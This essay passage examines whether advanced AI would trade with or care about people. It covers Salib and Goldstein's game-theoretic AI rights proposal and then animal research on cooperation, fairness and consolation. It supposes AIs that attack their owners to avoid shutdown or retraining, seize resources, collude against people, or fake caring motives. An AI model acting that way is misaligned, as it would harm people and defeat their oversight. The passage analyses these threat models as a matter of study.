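The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have developed the most detailed proposal for making trade worthwhile. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), starts from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. If the AI turns out to have goals of its own, its owner will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI therefore has little to lose by attacking, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000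 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two sides play it only once, because an attack ends the game.

Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI could then sell a vaccine formula in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal because the stakes are small. A court could not enforce a promise never to attack, because nobody would be left to bring the case. In their model, each ordinary deal earns both sides 3 points. After 1,667 deals, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking at the start, so attacking would have been a mistake.

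The model depends on a very long future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But with R = 3, G = 5,000 and V = 0, the formula requires δ to be at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000, so no number of deals can match the 5,000. The model also treats the 5,000 as a one-time gain. If the captured land and computers kept producing 3 or more points per round, trade would never make up the difference, however patient the AI was.

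A long future also isn't enough by itself. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, even when both sides would gain more from peace, each still does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. They think legal rights could help here too, by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

Trade also has to remain profitable after AIs surpass people at every task. Salib and Goldstein argue that it can if the AI is short of something that human workers hardly use. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, even though it could do the job better, because controlling repair robots would take up chips it could use to find primes. If it is short of energy, people are competing with it for that energy, and it would do better to let them "starve in the dark". A more powerful AI might build fusion reactors, which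 would solve its energy problem and leave it short of chips again. But it might also design repair robots that needed very little computing, and then it would have no reason to employ people even if chips were scarce.

A large gap in power can also reduce the share that people would get from a peaceful deal. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. Now suppose that the AI had a 99% chance of winning and that the war would destroy only 1%. The AI could expect about 98% from fighting and people about 1%. Both would still do better with peace, but any deal they would both accept would leave people with only about 1% to 2%.

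People might also lose their share without a war. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply pointed to the comparative advantage that human labour might keep, and to what economists call cost disease. When machines make some goods very cheap, a larger share of spending can shift to slow work that still needs people, as happened when farming and manufacturing became more productive in the twentieth century. This would protect people's incomes only if buyers kept wanting things that only people could supply.

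Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation is impossible with an AI so powerful that it could win a conflict with trivial losses and would gain nothing from trade. They expect rights to matter for AIs of moderate power, which people cannot easily control but which still have something to lose in a conflict. They would not give AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because AIs could use these rights to upset the balance of power. The proposal therefore works only if people can keep AIs within that moderate range.

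Even there, peace may be hard to maintain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that two standard causes of war are especially likely between people and AIs. One is poor information, since people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works. The other is that binding commitments are hard to make. If an AI is growing stronger, its promise to honour today's bargain may be worth little in ten years. If both sides can foresee when V will overtake R, that date may work like the known last round of a repeated game and give them reasons to stop cooperating well before it arrives.

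### Could AIs restrain one another?

An AI that could easily defeat people might still have to worry about other AIs. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that owners who rely on stable property rights have a reason not to rob anyone, even when robbery would be easy, because they could be the next victims if robbery became normal. An AI with property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone. Assadi, who is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, discussed the proposal in a February 2026 interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026).

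Under this argument, V would stay low because an AI that robbed people would then have to live among AIs that distrusted or punished it. The argument has a considerable advantage over the other proposals because it doesn't require people to be strong. But the AIs would have to be strong enough to threaten one another and would have to see the robbery of people as a danger to themselves. European settlers took Native Americans' land while respecting one another's title deeds. AIs could draw a similar line between machines and people, and copies of the same model might find it especially easy to agree on one. The argument is more convincing if AIs differ greatly in ability, because a weaker AI might reasonably wonder whether the stronger ones would rob it too.

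Omohundro suggested another way the weak might survive among the strong. His talk on cooperation, announced by Self-Aware Systems (2009), described a contest in which each entity makes its structure so complicated that rivals waste resources trying to understand it. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction". Some kinds of problems seem easier to pose than to solve, so a weaker entity might make an attack use more resources than the attacker would gain. This would lower G, but the weaker side would have to be able to redesign itself. Omohundro was discussing entities that can alter their own physical structure, and people can't redesign their bodies or farmland in this way.

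### Dependence and unequal partners in nature

AIs currently depend on people to make their chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres, so an AI that got rid of people today would soon stop working. V is therefore very low, and even a selfish AI with a long future has good reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein note that people are still better at much physical work, such as folding laundry, but they don't expect this advantage to last long. AI companies have a strong commercial motive to end it, because a machine that needs fewer human workers is cheaper to run. For dependence to protect people in the long run, people will probably have to preserve it on purpose and give up some profit.

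Some very unequal species form lasting partnerships. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such partnerships as a possible model for people and AIs. The bacteria in our intestines help us digest food, and in return they get a place to live. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam among them, although a wolf could kill a young monkey. The wolves hunt rodents there and mostly leave the monkeys alone.

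The best-known case is the cleaner fish, such as the wrasse in Trivers's example, which often works inside the grouper's mouth. The grouper would gain only a small meal by swallowing it, so G is low. But new parasites keep arriving and the grouper can't remove them itself, so it would be worse off later without a cleaner. Cleaners also stay at fixed places on the reef, so the two are likely to meet again. Cooperation therefore benefits the grouper even if it feels nothing for the wrasse.

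The wrasse and the grouper show that cooperation doesn't require partners of equal strength. But the wrasse does need the grouper to have no better way of getting clean, and the partnership has lasted partly because groupers can't invent one. An AI could invent substitutes for human labour, and people are already helping it to do so.

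## Why did evolution produce caring and not only calculation?

If people one day have nothing that a powerful AI needs, reciprocity will give it no reason to treat them well, but caring still would. The argument from social animals therefore needs evolution to have produced animals that care. Several theories explain why a bat that is fond of its roostmates might do better than one that only counts favours, though at first sight the second bat could do just as well. These theories are the best theoretical support for the argument's second premise, that selection for cooperation tends to produce caring as well.

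### What a trait is for and what an animal wants

A mother who gets up at three in the morning to feed her baby is helping to spread her genes, but she gets up because she wants the baby to be fed and comfortable. She may never have heard of genes. Biologists call the reason that selection favoured a behaviour its ultimate cause, and whatever sets the behaviour off in the animal its proximate cause. Parental love is unselfish in its proximate cause, even though its ultimate cause sounds selfish.

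An impulse can evolve because it brought benefits and still be unselfish as a motive. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls this "motivational autonomy" in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008) and uses sex as an example. As far as anyone knows, animals have no idea that sex leads to offspring, so they can't be having it for the sake of offspring. Similarly, the rewards of helping a companion usually come too late for an animal to connect them with the help.

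The distinction is also a reason not to infer kindness from helpful behaviour. Biologists call it altruism when a honeybee dies defending its hive by stinging an intruder, but de Waal thinks the bee is more likely to be aggressive than kind.

A sceptic could say that the mother only wants to stop the crying because it distresses her. De Waal accepts that empathy gives helpers a personal stake in the other's welfare, but a truly selfish individual could walk away from someone in need. The psychologist Daniel Batson reports in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) that 35 years of laboratory experiments strongly support the idea that feeling for someone in need produces a wish for that person's good as an end in itself. Robert Cialdini and others have disputed this, and de Waal doubts there is a satisfactory answer to how altruistic altruism really is.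 Batson left open how such a motive could have evolved.

### Care that began with offspring

De Waal traces caring back to parenting. Birds and mammals that noticed their young were cold or hungry, and were moved by it, probably left more descendants than indifferent parents. Once a cry could move a parent, it could also move other animals. Mammals keep their distress calls into adulthood, which suggests the calls still bring help. Male macaques injured while trying to join a new group often return for a while to the group they were born in, where companions are more likely to clean their wounds.

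If this is right, parenthood created caring, and the benefits of cooperation helped spread it to friends and allies. That makes the evolution of caring easier to explain, since cooperation didn't have to create it from nothing. But it also makes the explanation less useful for predicting how machines will behave, because they have no helpless young to raise. Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that engineers give AI something like the maternal instincts it did not get from evolution.

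Care that spreads this way also spreads unevenly. De Waal notes that empathy is stronger towards those who are familiar, similar or close, and that it can turn into pleasure at the suffering of strangers and cheats. In one brain-imaging study, men who saw an unfair player in pain showed activity in areas associated with reward. Empathy sometimes extends to other species, as when a bonobo tried to rescue an injured bird, but an AI that cared mainly about its own kind would fit the animal pattern quite well.

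### Emotions as commitments

Other accounts start from a problem that calculation can't solve. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears she will go to the police. She promises not to, but she would lose nothing by breaking the promise once she was free, so he has no reason to believe her. She would be safer if she were unable to break a promise and he knew it.

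The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can bind people in this way. A blush may embarrass a liar, but Frank (1987) pointed out in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that being known to blush is a great advantage where people need to trust you.

Suppose you have €3, which will double if you hand it to a partner, who then decides how much to give back. A partner who wants only money will keep all €6. You can foresee this, so you keep your €3 and she gets nothing. But if you know that guilt would make her return €4, you will hand over the money, and she will end up with €2. Her guilt costs her €4, but she still does better than a partner without guilt, whom nobody trusts with money. Guilt can benefit her in this way even if you never meet again, so it can explain kindness that the repeated games in the earlier calculations cannot.

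Your partner would gain even more by looking like someone who feels guilt and then keeping the €6. If fakers became common, people would stop trusting the signs of guilt, and honest partners would lose their advantage. Frank's account therefore works only if the signs are hard to fake.

*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) describes how Frank gave anger a role similar to that of kindness, since an angry person will punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. A gangster known for burning down the shops of people who don't pay also benefits from commitment. Selection for commitment could therefore produce vengeful animals as well as caring ones.

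### Competing to be chosen

Guilt is an advantage in this example only because you can refuse to hand over the money. In Axelrod's tournaments, every program had to play every other, but many animals and people can choose their partners. *Biological markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994) showed how much this choice matters with an imaginary snake that guards a nest in the desert and needs a bird's tail to shade its eggs.

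The snake can raise two eggs alone, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird needs the snake's protection to breed, and it can raise five eggs with a short tail but only three with a long one. If only one bird applies, the snake accepts it whatever its tail length, so the bird grows a short tail. If two birds apply, the snake takes the one with the longer tail. Both birds therefore grow long tails, although they would raise more eggs on average if both grew short ones. Competition makes the birds more generous to the snake than they would be if it had no alternative.

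Noë and Hammerstein limited their model to goods that nobody can take by force. If the snake could keep a bird captive, it wouldn't need the bird's consent, so this theory has the same weakness as reciprocity when one side is far more powerful.

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, compare two partners who have both been reliable so far. One respects other people's interests when it benefits him, and the other does so because she values it. If you can tell them apart, you should choose her, because she is less likely to cheat you when she could gain from it. A calculating partner may give himself away, for instance by cheating when he wrongly believes no one is watching, and gossip can then ruin his reputation with a whole community. Calculating every risk also takes effort. Baumard and colleagues conclude that the most efficient way to get a good moral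 reputation may be to be a genuinely moral person. They suggest that selection first favoured fair dealing out of self-interest, and that competition between fair dealers then favoured those who valued fairness for its own sake.

Valuing fairness is not the same as caring. A perfectly fair grocery trader would never overcharge the old man, even if nobody could find out, but might stop delivering when the man's money ran out. Baumard and colleagues acknowledge that partner choice favours fairness over self-sacrifice. Warneken's *From partner choice to equity* objects that their theory doesn't explain why people often help those in need even when that means disregarding what others have earned. Roberts's *Competitive morality* (2013) argues that competition for partners can take morality further than mutual benefit does, because people invest in behaviour that makes them more desirable partners.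 If so, partner choice could produce something closer to the nurse than to the trader, though some of that generosity might be strategic.

### The envelope game

If you ask a colleague to read your paper and she agrees at once, you will probably trust her more than one who first asks how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, turned this intuition into a repeated game between two players, whom we can call the helper and the partner. Each round has four steps:

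1. The helper receives an envelope. Inside is the amount she would gain by letting the partner down this time, which is usually small but occasionally large.
2. She decides whether to open it.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, stays or leaves. If he stays, another round follows with probability δ.

Suppose that the helper and the partner each earn 1 point when the helper cooperates. When the helper defects, the helper earns 2 points in nine rounds out of ten and 20 points in the tenth, and the partner always loses 10. Let δ be 0.8, so that a relationship lasts five rounds on average if the partner never chooses to leave. If the helper always cooperates, each earns an average of 5 points over the relationship.

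If the partner leaves only when the helper defects, she can open every envelope, cooperate when the temptation is small and defect when it is large. That earns her about 10.4 points, while the partner expects to lose about 0.4, so he would do better to leave after the first round. A helper who looks may have cooperated in every round so far and still be a bad partner, because she is waiting for the round worth 20 points.

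But if the partner leaves as soon as the helper looks, she can profit from a temptation only once. The best she can do by defecting is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points on average, which is less than the 5 she gets by never looking and always cooperating. In general, cooperation without looking is an equilibrium when

a/(1−δ) ≥ p × c₁ + (1−p) × c₂.

Here a is what the helper earns by cooperating, c₁ and c₂ are the small and large temptations, and p is the chance that the temptation is small. If she looks, the relationship has to be worth at least as much as the *largest* temptation, so a/(1−δ) ≥ c₂. In the example, the relationship is worth 5, which is more than the average temptation of 3.8 but much less than the largest one of 20, so the partner can trust a helper who never looks but not one who does. With these payoffs, δ must be at least 0.74 for cooperation without looking and at least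 0.95 for cooperation with looking.

Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking, and others on constant defection, which is always an equilibrium. The equation they used describes some kinds of learning as well as genetic evolution, so the result could apply to agents that learn. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) presents a similar model that doesn't need repeated rounds.

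People do seem to judge one another in this way. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which volunteers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet immediately than of those who hesitated first. Baumard and colleagues describe another in which volunteers judged a hospital administrator who could save either a boy's life or a million dollars. They approved most when he quickly chose the boy, and a long delay could lower their opinion of him even if he eventually made the same choice. Attention also predicts behavior. *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* reports that volunteers who paid more attention to the other player's payoffs cooperated more. Speed is a less reliable clue, since *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure made people more self-regarding.

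An agent can cooperate without checking the cost to itself for reasons other than caring. Someone who keeps promises out of rigid principle doesn't check either, and Hoffman and colleagues apply their model to principles and taboos as well as to love. But they also note that we want people to ignore the costs to themselves while paying close attention to the costs to us. A caring person does both, while someone following a fixed rule probably does the second less well.

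The model also suggests when caring might end. Hoffman and colleagues expect love to survive a single temptation but not a permanent change in what someone could get elsewhere, as when a person becomes unexpectedly successful and falls out of love. In the numerical example, if the large temptation rises from 20 points to 50, the average temptation becomes 6.8, and even a helper who never looks does better to defect. An AI that became much more powerful than people could face a similar change.

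### Which conditions could machines meet?

These accounts work only if partners are free to leave and motives are hard to fake. Calculation must also have drawbacks or be visible to others, and people must live long enough, in small enough groups, for a bad reputation to harm them. Early humans may well have met all of these conditions. Baumard and colleagues cite an anthropologist's description of the Chenchu, hunter-gatherers in India, among whom a man who had quarrelled with his group could usually join one of only two or three others. A man known to be selfish could soon have no group left to join.

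People can stop using an AI system they don't trust, so its makers have a commercial reason to keep that trust. But people could lose this freedom if they came to depend on one system or if an AI could achieve its goals by force. An AI model may also deal with millions of strangers rather than a small group. But its copies share a name, so a betrayal by one could damage the reputation of all.

It is harder to say whether machines could fake their motives. A person can't easily control a blush, while a chatbot can write a warm sentence whatever its motives are. But engineers can examine a machine's internal workings and run it repeatedly in the same situation, which nobody can do with a friend. If they learn to recognise motives reliably, faking them might be harder for a machine than for a person.

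A machine can calculate with little effort, and it may be able to check how large a temptation is without any visible delay. A partner who can't tell whether the helper has looked can punish only defection, and in the example that isn't enough to keep the helper honest. Full records of a machine's reasoning could show the partner whether it had looked. A machine that cared about no one might also be able to prove that it would keep a promise, and the AI risk writer Nate Soares argues that other mechanisms can serve the purposes that feelings serve in us. But a promise covers only situations that somebody foresaw, so a partner who expected surprises would still have a reason to choose a machine that cared.

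## Do monkeys and apes object to unequal pay?

If competition for partners can make people value fairness for its own sake, it may have done the same to other animals that cooperate with non-relatives. In a video that many people take as proof, a capuchin monkey throws a piece of cucumber at a researcher after its neighbour gets a grape. The monkey seems to show inequity aversion, which means objecting to an unequal division because it is unequal, but it could have other reasons for throwing the cucumber. Researchers have spent more than twenty years trying to distinguish these explanations.

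### The cucumber and the grape

Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported the original experiment in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). They worked with brown capuchins that already knew how to trade a small granite stone for food. Two monkeys sat in adjoining compartments with mesh between them and took turns:

1. Brosnan gave one monkey the stone and held out her open hand.
2. The monkey had 60 seconds to put the stone in her hand.
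3. If it did, she took a piece of food from a bowl that both monkeys could see and offered it.

A monkey could refuse by not handing back the stone or by rejecting the food. All the capuchins would trade for cucumber, but when they had a choice they picked grape at least 90% of the time. In early trials the males behaved the same whether or not their partner got grapes, and the main experiment covered only the five females. Each female traded for cucumber throughout, with 25 exchanges per session and two sessions in each of four conditions:

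| Condition | What happened in the next compartment |
|---|---|
| Equality | A partner traded for cucumber |
| Inequality | A partner traded for a grape |
| Effort control | A partner got a grape without trading |
| Food control | There was no partner, and grapes piled up |

In the equality condition, the females failed to return the stone less than 5% of the time. They refused significantly more often in the other three conditions, especially when the partner got a grape for nothing. In slightly more than half of all refusals, they rejected the food itself, although they happily ate the same cucumber when the partner had cucumber too.

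Refusals also rose in the food control, where no other monkey was present to envy, which is a problem for the fairness interpretation. Brosnan and de Waal relied instead on how refusals changed during a session. They became more frequent when a partner was eating grapes and less frequent when the grapes piled up uneaten. With only five animals, the test they first used could not have reached the usual threshold for significance. In *Fair refusal by capuchin monkeys* (2004), a reply to critics, they compared the two trends directly and found a clear difference.

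That difference is still hard to interpret because a monkey in the food control was also alone, which is unusual for a capuchin. Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, acknowledges that being alone may make monkeys uneasy. Later experiments therefore kept the partner and showed both animals a grape before giving both cucumber. Brosnan also writes that neither kind of control had a strong effect, which doesn't fit the marked rise in refusals that she and de Waal reported for the food control in 2003.

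### Disappointment with the food or with the person

An airline passenger who walks past empty first-class seats on his way to the back of the plane may enjoy his own seat less for having seen them. He may also be annoyed with the attendant for not offering him one. Neither reaction has anything to do with other passengers. He is comparing himself with someone else only if he minds more when the man beside him gets the upgrade.

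The same three reactions could make a monkey refuse cucumber. Researchers can test for the comparison by putting the better food in an empty cage, and for annoyance with the experimenter by having a machine hand out the food. Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017), in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, did both with nine chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee put a tool into an apparatus to get a poor reward, while a better reward went to a partner or an empty cage. The food was delivered either by a person or by a machine that a hidden researcher operated with strings.

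Engelmann and colleagues found that the chimpanzees refused food more often when a person delivered it, but not when they had a partner. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology (2017), Jan Engelmann concluded that chimpanzees compare how someone treats them with how that individual could treat them, but don't compare their rewards with those of others.

Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023), in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, repeated the design with twelve macaques that pulled a lever for poor food. These are the median shares of food that the monkeys refused in a session:

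| | Well-fed partner present | Nobody next door |
|---|---|---|
| **Person delivers the food** | 16.7% | 25% |
| **Machine delivers the food** | 0% | 4.2% |

The left-hand column has the lower numbers, but it should have the higher ones if the macaques resented a luckier neighbour. Perhaps monkeys eat more readily in company, or feel they are competing for food. Disappointment with the person can't explain everything either, because when both monkeys got poor food from a person who had better food available, they refused almost none of it. Titchener and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may not have expected better food in those sessions because the person never reached for it. They conclude that the monkeys' behaviour had more than one cause.

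In *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019) object that disappointment with the experimenter could be a sense of unfairness, directed at the person instead of the partner. They add that it takes some intelligence for a chimpanzee to realise that a person could have been more generous. Both points seem right, but a chimpanzee that reacts this way is objecting to its own treatment, and it could do so even if no other chimpanzee existed.

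### The meta-analysis

Most of these experiments used only a few animals, and their results often conflicted. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) asked other researchers for their raw data and combined it in a single analysis. They obtained data from 23 of the 30 eligible studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. Their statistical models allowed the effect to vary between species, studies and individuals.

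The models' estimates are in log-odds, so the last column below converts each one into refusals per 100 offers, for an animal that normally refuses 10. The odds of a refusal are the number of refusals for each acceptance. An estimate of 0.257 multiplies those odds by e^0.257, or about 1.29. The animal's normal odds are 10 to 90, and multiplying them by 1.29 gives between 12 and 13 refusals per 100 offers.

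| Comparison | Estimate (95% interval) | p | Refusals per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, all species | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 0.09 | 12.6 (9.7 to 16.1) |
| Partner treated better, chimpanzees | −0.075 (−0.640 to 0.514) | 0.81 | 9.3 (5.5 to 15.7) |
| Partner treated better, capuchins | 0.375 (−0.294 to 0.979) | 0.29 | 13.9 (7.6 to 22.8) |
| Better food in view, all species | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 0.03 | 15.7 (11.0 to 22.4) |
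| Partner treated better, compared with better food merely in view | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 0.99 | 10.0 (7.0 to 13.6) |

The last row matters most. In the 17 studies that allowed the comparison, animals refused about as often when the better food was only visible as when a partner actually got it. If they had been comparing themselves with the partner, they should have refused more often when the partner got the better food.

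The results for single species are much less certain. In capuchins, the interval is wide enough to include an effect that more than doubles refusals, and only three capuchin studies, with 30 animals, allowed the comparison in the last row. The effect of disappointment was also not significant in capuchins or chimpanzees when Ritov and colleagues analysed each species separately. They planned the tests of inequity aversion in advance but added the tests of disappointment later. The analysis is strong evidence against the idea that cooperative animals in general resent a luckier partner, but it doesn't rule out such resentment in capuchins.

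It also covers only one kind of experiment, in which an animal works for a reward and then accepts or refuses it. Ritov and colleagues left out tasks in which two animals work together or one chooses between ways of dividing rewards, and conditions in which animals got food without working. They also left out all the research on dogs, which usually counts how many commands a dog obeys before it stops. Dogs may be the best remaining evidence that animals really compare their rewards with a partner's. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (2018) reports that dogs that received no reward worked longer when alone than when a partner was getting rewards, which disappointment with the experimenter can't explain by itself. The seven studies that Ritov and colleagues could not obtain would probably not have changed the result much, as only one of them had reported inequity aversion.

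### The case for the defence

Brosnan's review, which appeared the year before the meta-analysis, gives several reasons why experiments might miss a real effect. Animals that receive food without working for it accept unequal shares. Even animals that have worked won't give up food they value highly, and hungry animals refuse less often. An animal may also notice that it is getting less but decide not to lose a meal by protesting. Children who accept a smaller reward often complain about it anyway, and dogs that accept one later spend less time with both the experimenter and the other dog.

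Ritov and colleagues had reduced some of these problems by including only conditions in which the animal worked. They add that hunger, or too small a difference between the foods, should also have hidden disappointment, but the animals still showed it.

Brosnan also relies on a pattern across species. Chimpanzees and capuchins often cooperate with non-relatives and have reacted to unequal rewards in several experiments, while orangutans, gorillas and squirrel monkeys cooperate less and mostly haven't reacted. This is what we'd expect if the reaction evolved to help animals leave partners who take too much. But when Ritov and colleagues looked only at species reported to react in at least one earlier study, all of them cooperative, they still found no significant effect.

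Some species also don't fit the pattern. Brosnan originally predicted that monkeys in which both parents raise the young would object to unequal rewards, but they generally haven't. She now suggests that these parents depend on each other too much to quarrel over a small reward. That may well be true, but the theory then fits cooperative species whether or not they protest.

The best new evidence for Brosnan's view comes from bonobos, which made up only five of the 302 animals in the meta-analysis. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. In the first experiment, bonobos traded a plastic tube for food, and both foods stayed in view whether or not the partner got the better one. The bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials, but they did so significantly more often when the partner got the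 better food. When the researchers added data from an earlier study, the odds of a successful trade were 3.25 times higher under equal pay.

Their second experiment copied the test in which either a person or a machine hands out the food. With the machine, the bonobos refused far more often when a partner was getting the better food than when the next room was empty. Inequity aversion predicts this, and disappointment with a person can't explain it. But when a person handed out the food, the bonobos did not refuse more often when a partner was getting the better food, although a person had also handed out the food in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this and call the second result only partially consistent with inequity aversion. Only three bonobos worked with the machine, and because a test was repeated, all three had the sessions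 with a partner first. The study is a good reason to test more bonobos, but it included six animals, too few to outweigh the pooled result.

Some of the doubters have proposed a middle position. Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025), in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, suggest that our ancestors first had expectations about how particular companions should treat them, which later developed into expectations of fairness. On this view, a chimpanzee's disappointment with an experimenter might be an early form of what became fairness in humans.

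### Apes in the ultimatum game

A capuchin that throws away her cucumber makes the division more unequal, since her partner still has the grape and she now has nothing. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People usually reject offers they consider unfair, giving up money to punish the proposer.

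Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello gave chimpanzees a version of the ultimatum game in 2007. The proposer chose between two preset divisions of ten raisins by pulling a tray partway. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both ate, or leave it, so that neither did. Proposers tended to choose what was best for themselves, and responders accepted almost any offer that gave them something, including two raisins when the proposer could have offered five. In 2012 Ingrid Kaiser and colleagues let the proposer steal from the responder's share before the responder decided. Chimpanzees and bonobos both stole consistently, and responders never rejected an offer that left them any food.

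In 2013, however, Darby Proctor and colleagues, including de Waal and Brosnan, reported that chimpanzees play the ultimatum game much as people do. A chimpanzee chose between a token that paid both animals equally and one that favoured the chooser. Choosers mostly picked the equal token when the partner had to cooperate for either to be paid, but preferred the selfish one when the partner had no say. Partners never refused an unequal offer, so the experiment provides no evidence that chimpanzees punish unfairness.

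Proctor and colleagues took this as evidence that human fairness has a long evolutionary history. Even if their finding is correct, it is discouraging for the argument that AI will care about people. The chimpanzees shared equally when the partner could block the payment, and stopped when it couldn't. Their fairness depended on the partner having power over them, and people may not have such power over an advanced AI.

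### Objecting to one's own advantage

If the meta-analysis is wrong and capuchins do resent a neighbour's grapes, their resentment would help explain how animals avoid exploitation, and so how cooperation survives. But it wouldn't show that they care about each other, because a monkey who objects to getting less wants more for herself or less for her neighbour. The grocery trader, who helps only for profit, would be just as indignant if a rival got a better price. An AI that strongly disliked getting less than others might object to people having more than it does.

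Objecting to getting *more* than a companion would be better evidence, since wanting the food can't explain it. Brosnan knows of this only in chimpanzees. In a 2010 experiment she and her colleagues ran with 16 chimpanzees, the animals refused a good reward more often when their partner got a poor one than when both got the good one. They refused even more often when they got less themselves.

Other researchers have looked for this reaction and not found it. *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) found that children objected both to getting less and to getting more, while the nine chimpanzees tried only to get as much as possible for themselves. In *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* (2021), macaques that had worked together showed more stress and aggression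 after receiving the smaller share, but not after receiving the larger one. The reaction is not universal even among people. Brosnan cites a study of children in seven societies, who objected to getting less in all seven but to getting more in only three.

The evidence that any nonhuman animal objects to getting more than its partner rests mainly on one experiment with chimpanzees, and it is weak evidence that they care about their partners. When a chimpanzee refuses the better reward, its partner gets no extra food. The chimpanzee may dislike the inequality, or it may worry about how a disappointed partner will behave once they are back in the same enclosure.

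## Do animals comfort and help one another out of concern?

Comfort and rescue are more promising evidence of caring than protests about food, because a chimpanzee that puts an arm around a screaming companion may help it, whereas refusing a better reward does a partner no good. But the helper often gains something too, so researchers have to work out what it wanted.

Research on comforting began at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, where de Waal and van Roosmalen recorded what chimpanzees did after fights (*Reconciliation and consolation among chimpanzees*, 1979). Former opponents often made contact soon afterwards, typically by kissing, and de Waal and van Roosmalen called this contact reconciliation. Victims also made contact with chimpanzees that had stayed out of the fight, typically by embracing them, which the paper called consolation. Researchers now usually use "consolation" only for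 friendly contact that a bystander offers a victim unprompted.

### How researchers measure comfort

Chimpanzees touch each other all day, so a victim might have received the same hug without the fight. To allow for this, observers watch the victim for a set time after the conflict, often ten minutes, and for the same length of time on a calm occasion a few days before or after. If a bystander made friendly contact only after the conflict, or made it sooner then, they call the pair of observations attracted. If the contact came only in the calm period, or came sooner there, they call the pair dispersed. The score for consolation is

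100 × (attracted pairs − dispersed pairs) / all pairs.

A score of zero means that the fight made no difference.

In *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) Consolation*, Romero and de Waal (2010) applied this method to 1,102 conflicts in two captive groups in Georgia. In one group, 19.3% of the pairs were attracted and 10.9% were dispersed. In the other, the figures were 20.6% and 13.3%. Victims got more comfort than usual, but after most fights no bystander offered any.

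How often apes comfort one another varies a great deal between groups. In *Within-species variation eclipses between-species differences in Pan consolation*, Brooker, Webb and colleagues (2025) observed 40 bonobos and 50 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries. At least one bystander comforted the victim in 127 of 276 episodes of distress. The researchers had no calm periods for comparison, but estimated from earlier studies that about 20 of the 127 might have been chance contacts. They had expected bonobos to comfort more than chimpanzees but found no difference. In two studies of wild chimpanzees that they cite, bystanders comforted victims after about 22% of conflicts at Mahale in Tanzania but only 3.3% at Budongo in Uganda, which was no more often than in calm periods.

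### What might the bystander gain?

A bystander could have at least four reasons to approach a victim, and each leads to a different prediction:

| Explanation | Who should comfort the victim most | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the victim | The victim's friends and relatives | The victim calms down |
| Relationship repair | The aggressor's friends and relatives | The opponents get on again |
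| Self-protection | Animals the victim often attacks | The victim leaves the bystander alone |
| Calming oneself | Bystanders upset by the fight | The bystander calms down |

Wittig and Boesch (2010), in *Receiving Post-Conflict Affiliation from the Enemy's Friend Reconciles Former Opponents*, tested three explanations for why bystanders approach opponents after a fight, using wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire. They saw 876 aggressive interactions, and adult bystanders approached the aggressor after 83 of them and the victim after only 26. Females who comforted a victim tended to be good friends of the aggressor, as if they were making peace on a friend's behalf. The opponents resumed their normal friendly contact only when the aggressor's good friend had comforted the victim. Wittig and Boesch found strong evidence for relationship repair, moderate evidence for consolation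 and none for self-protection.

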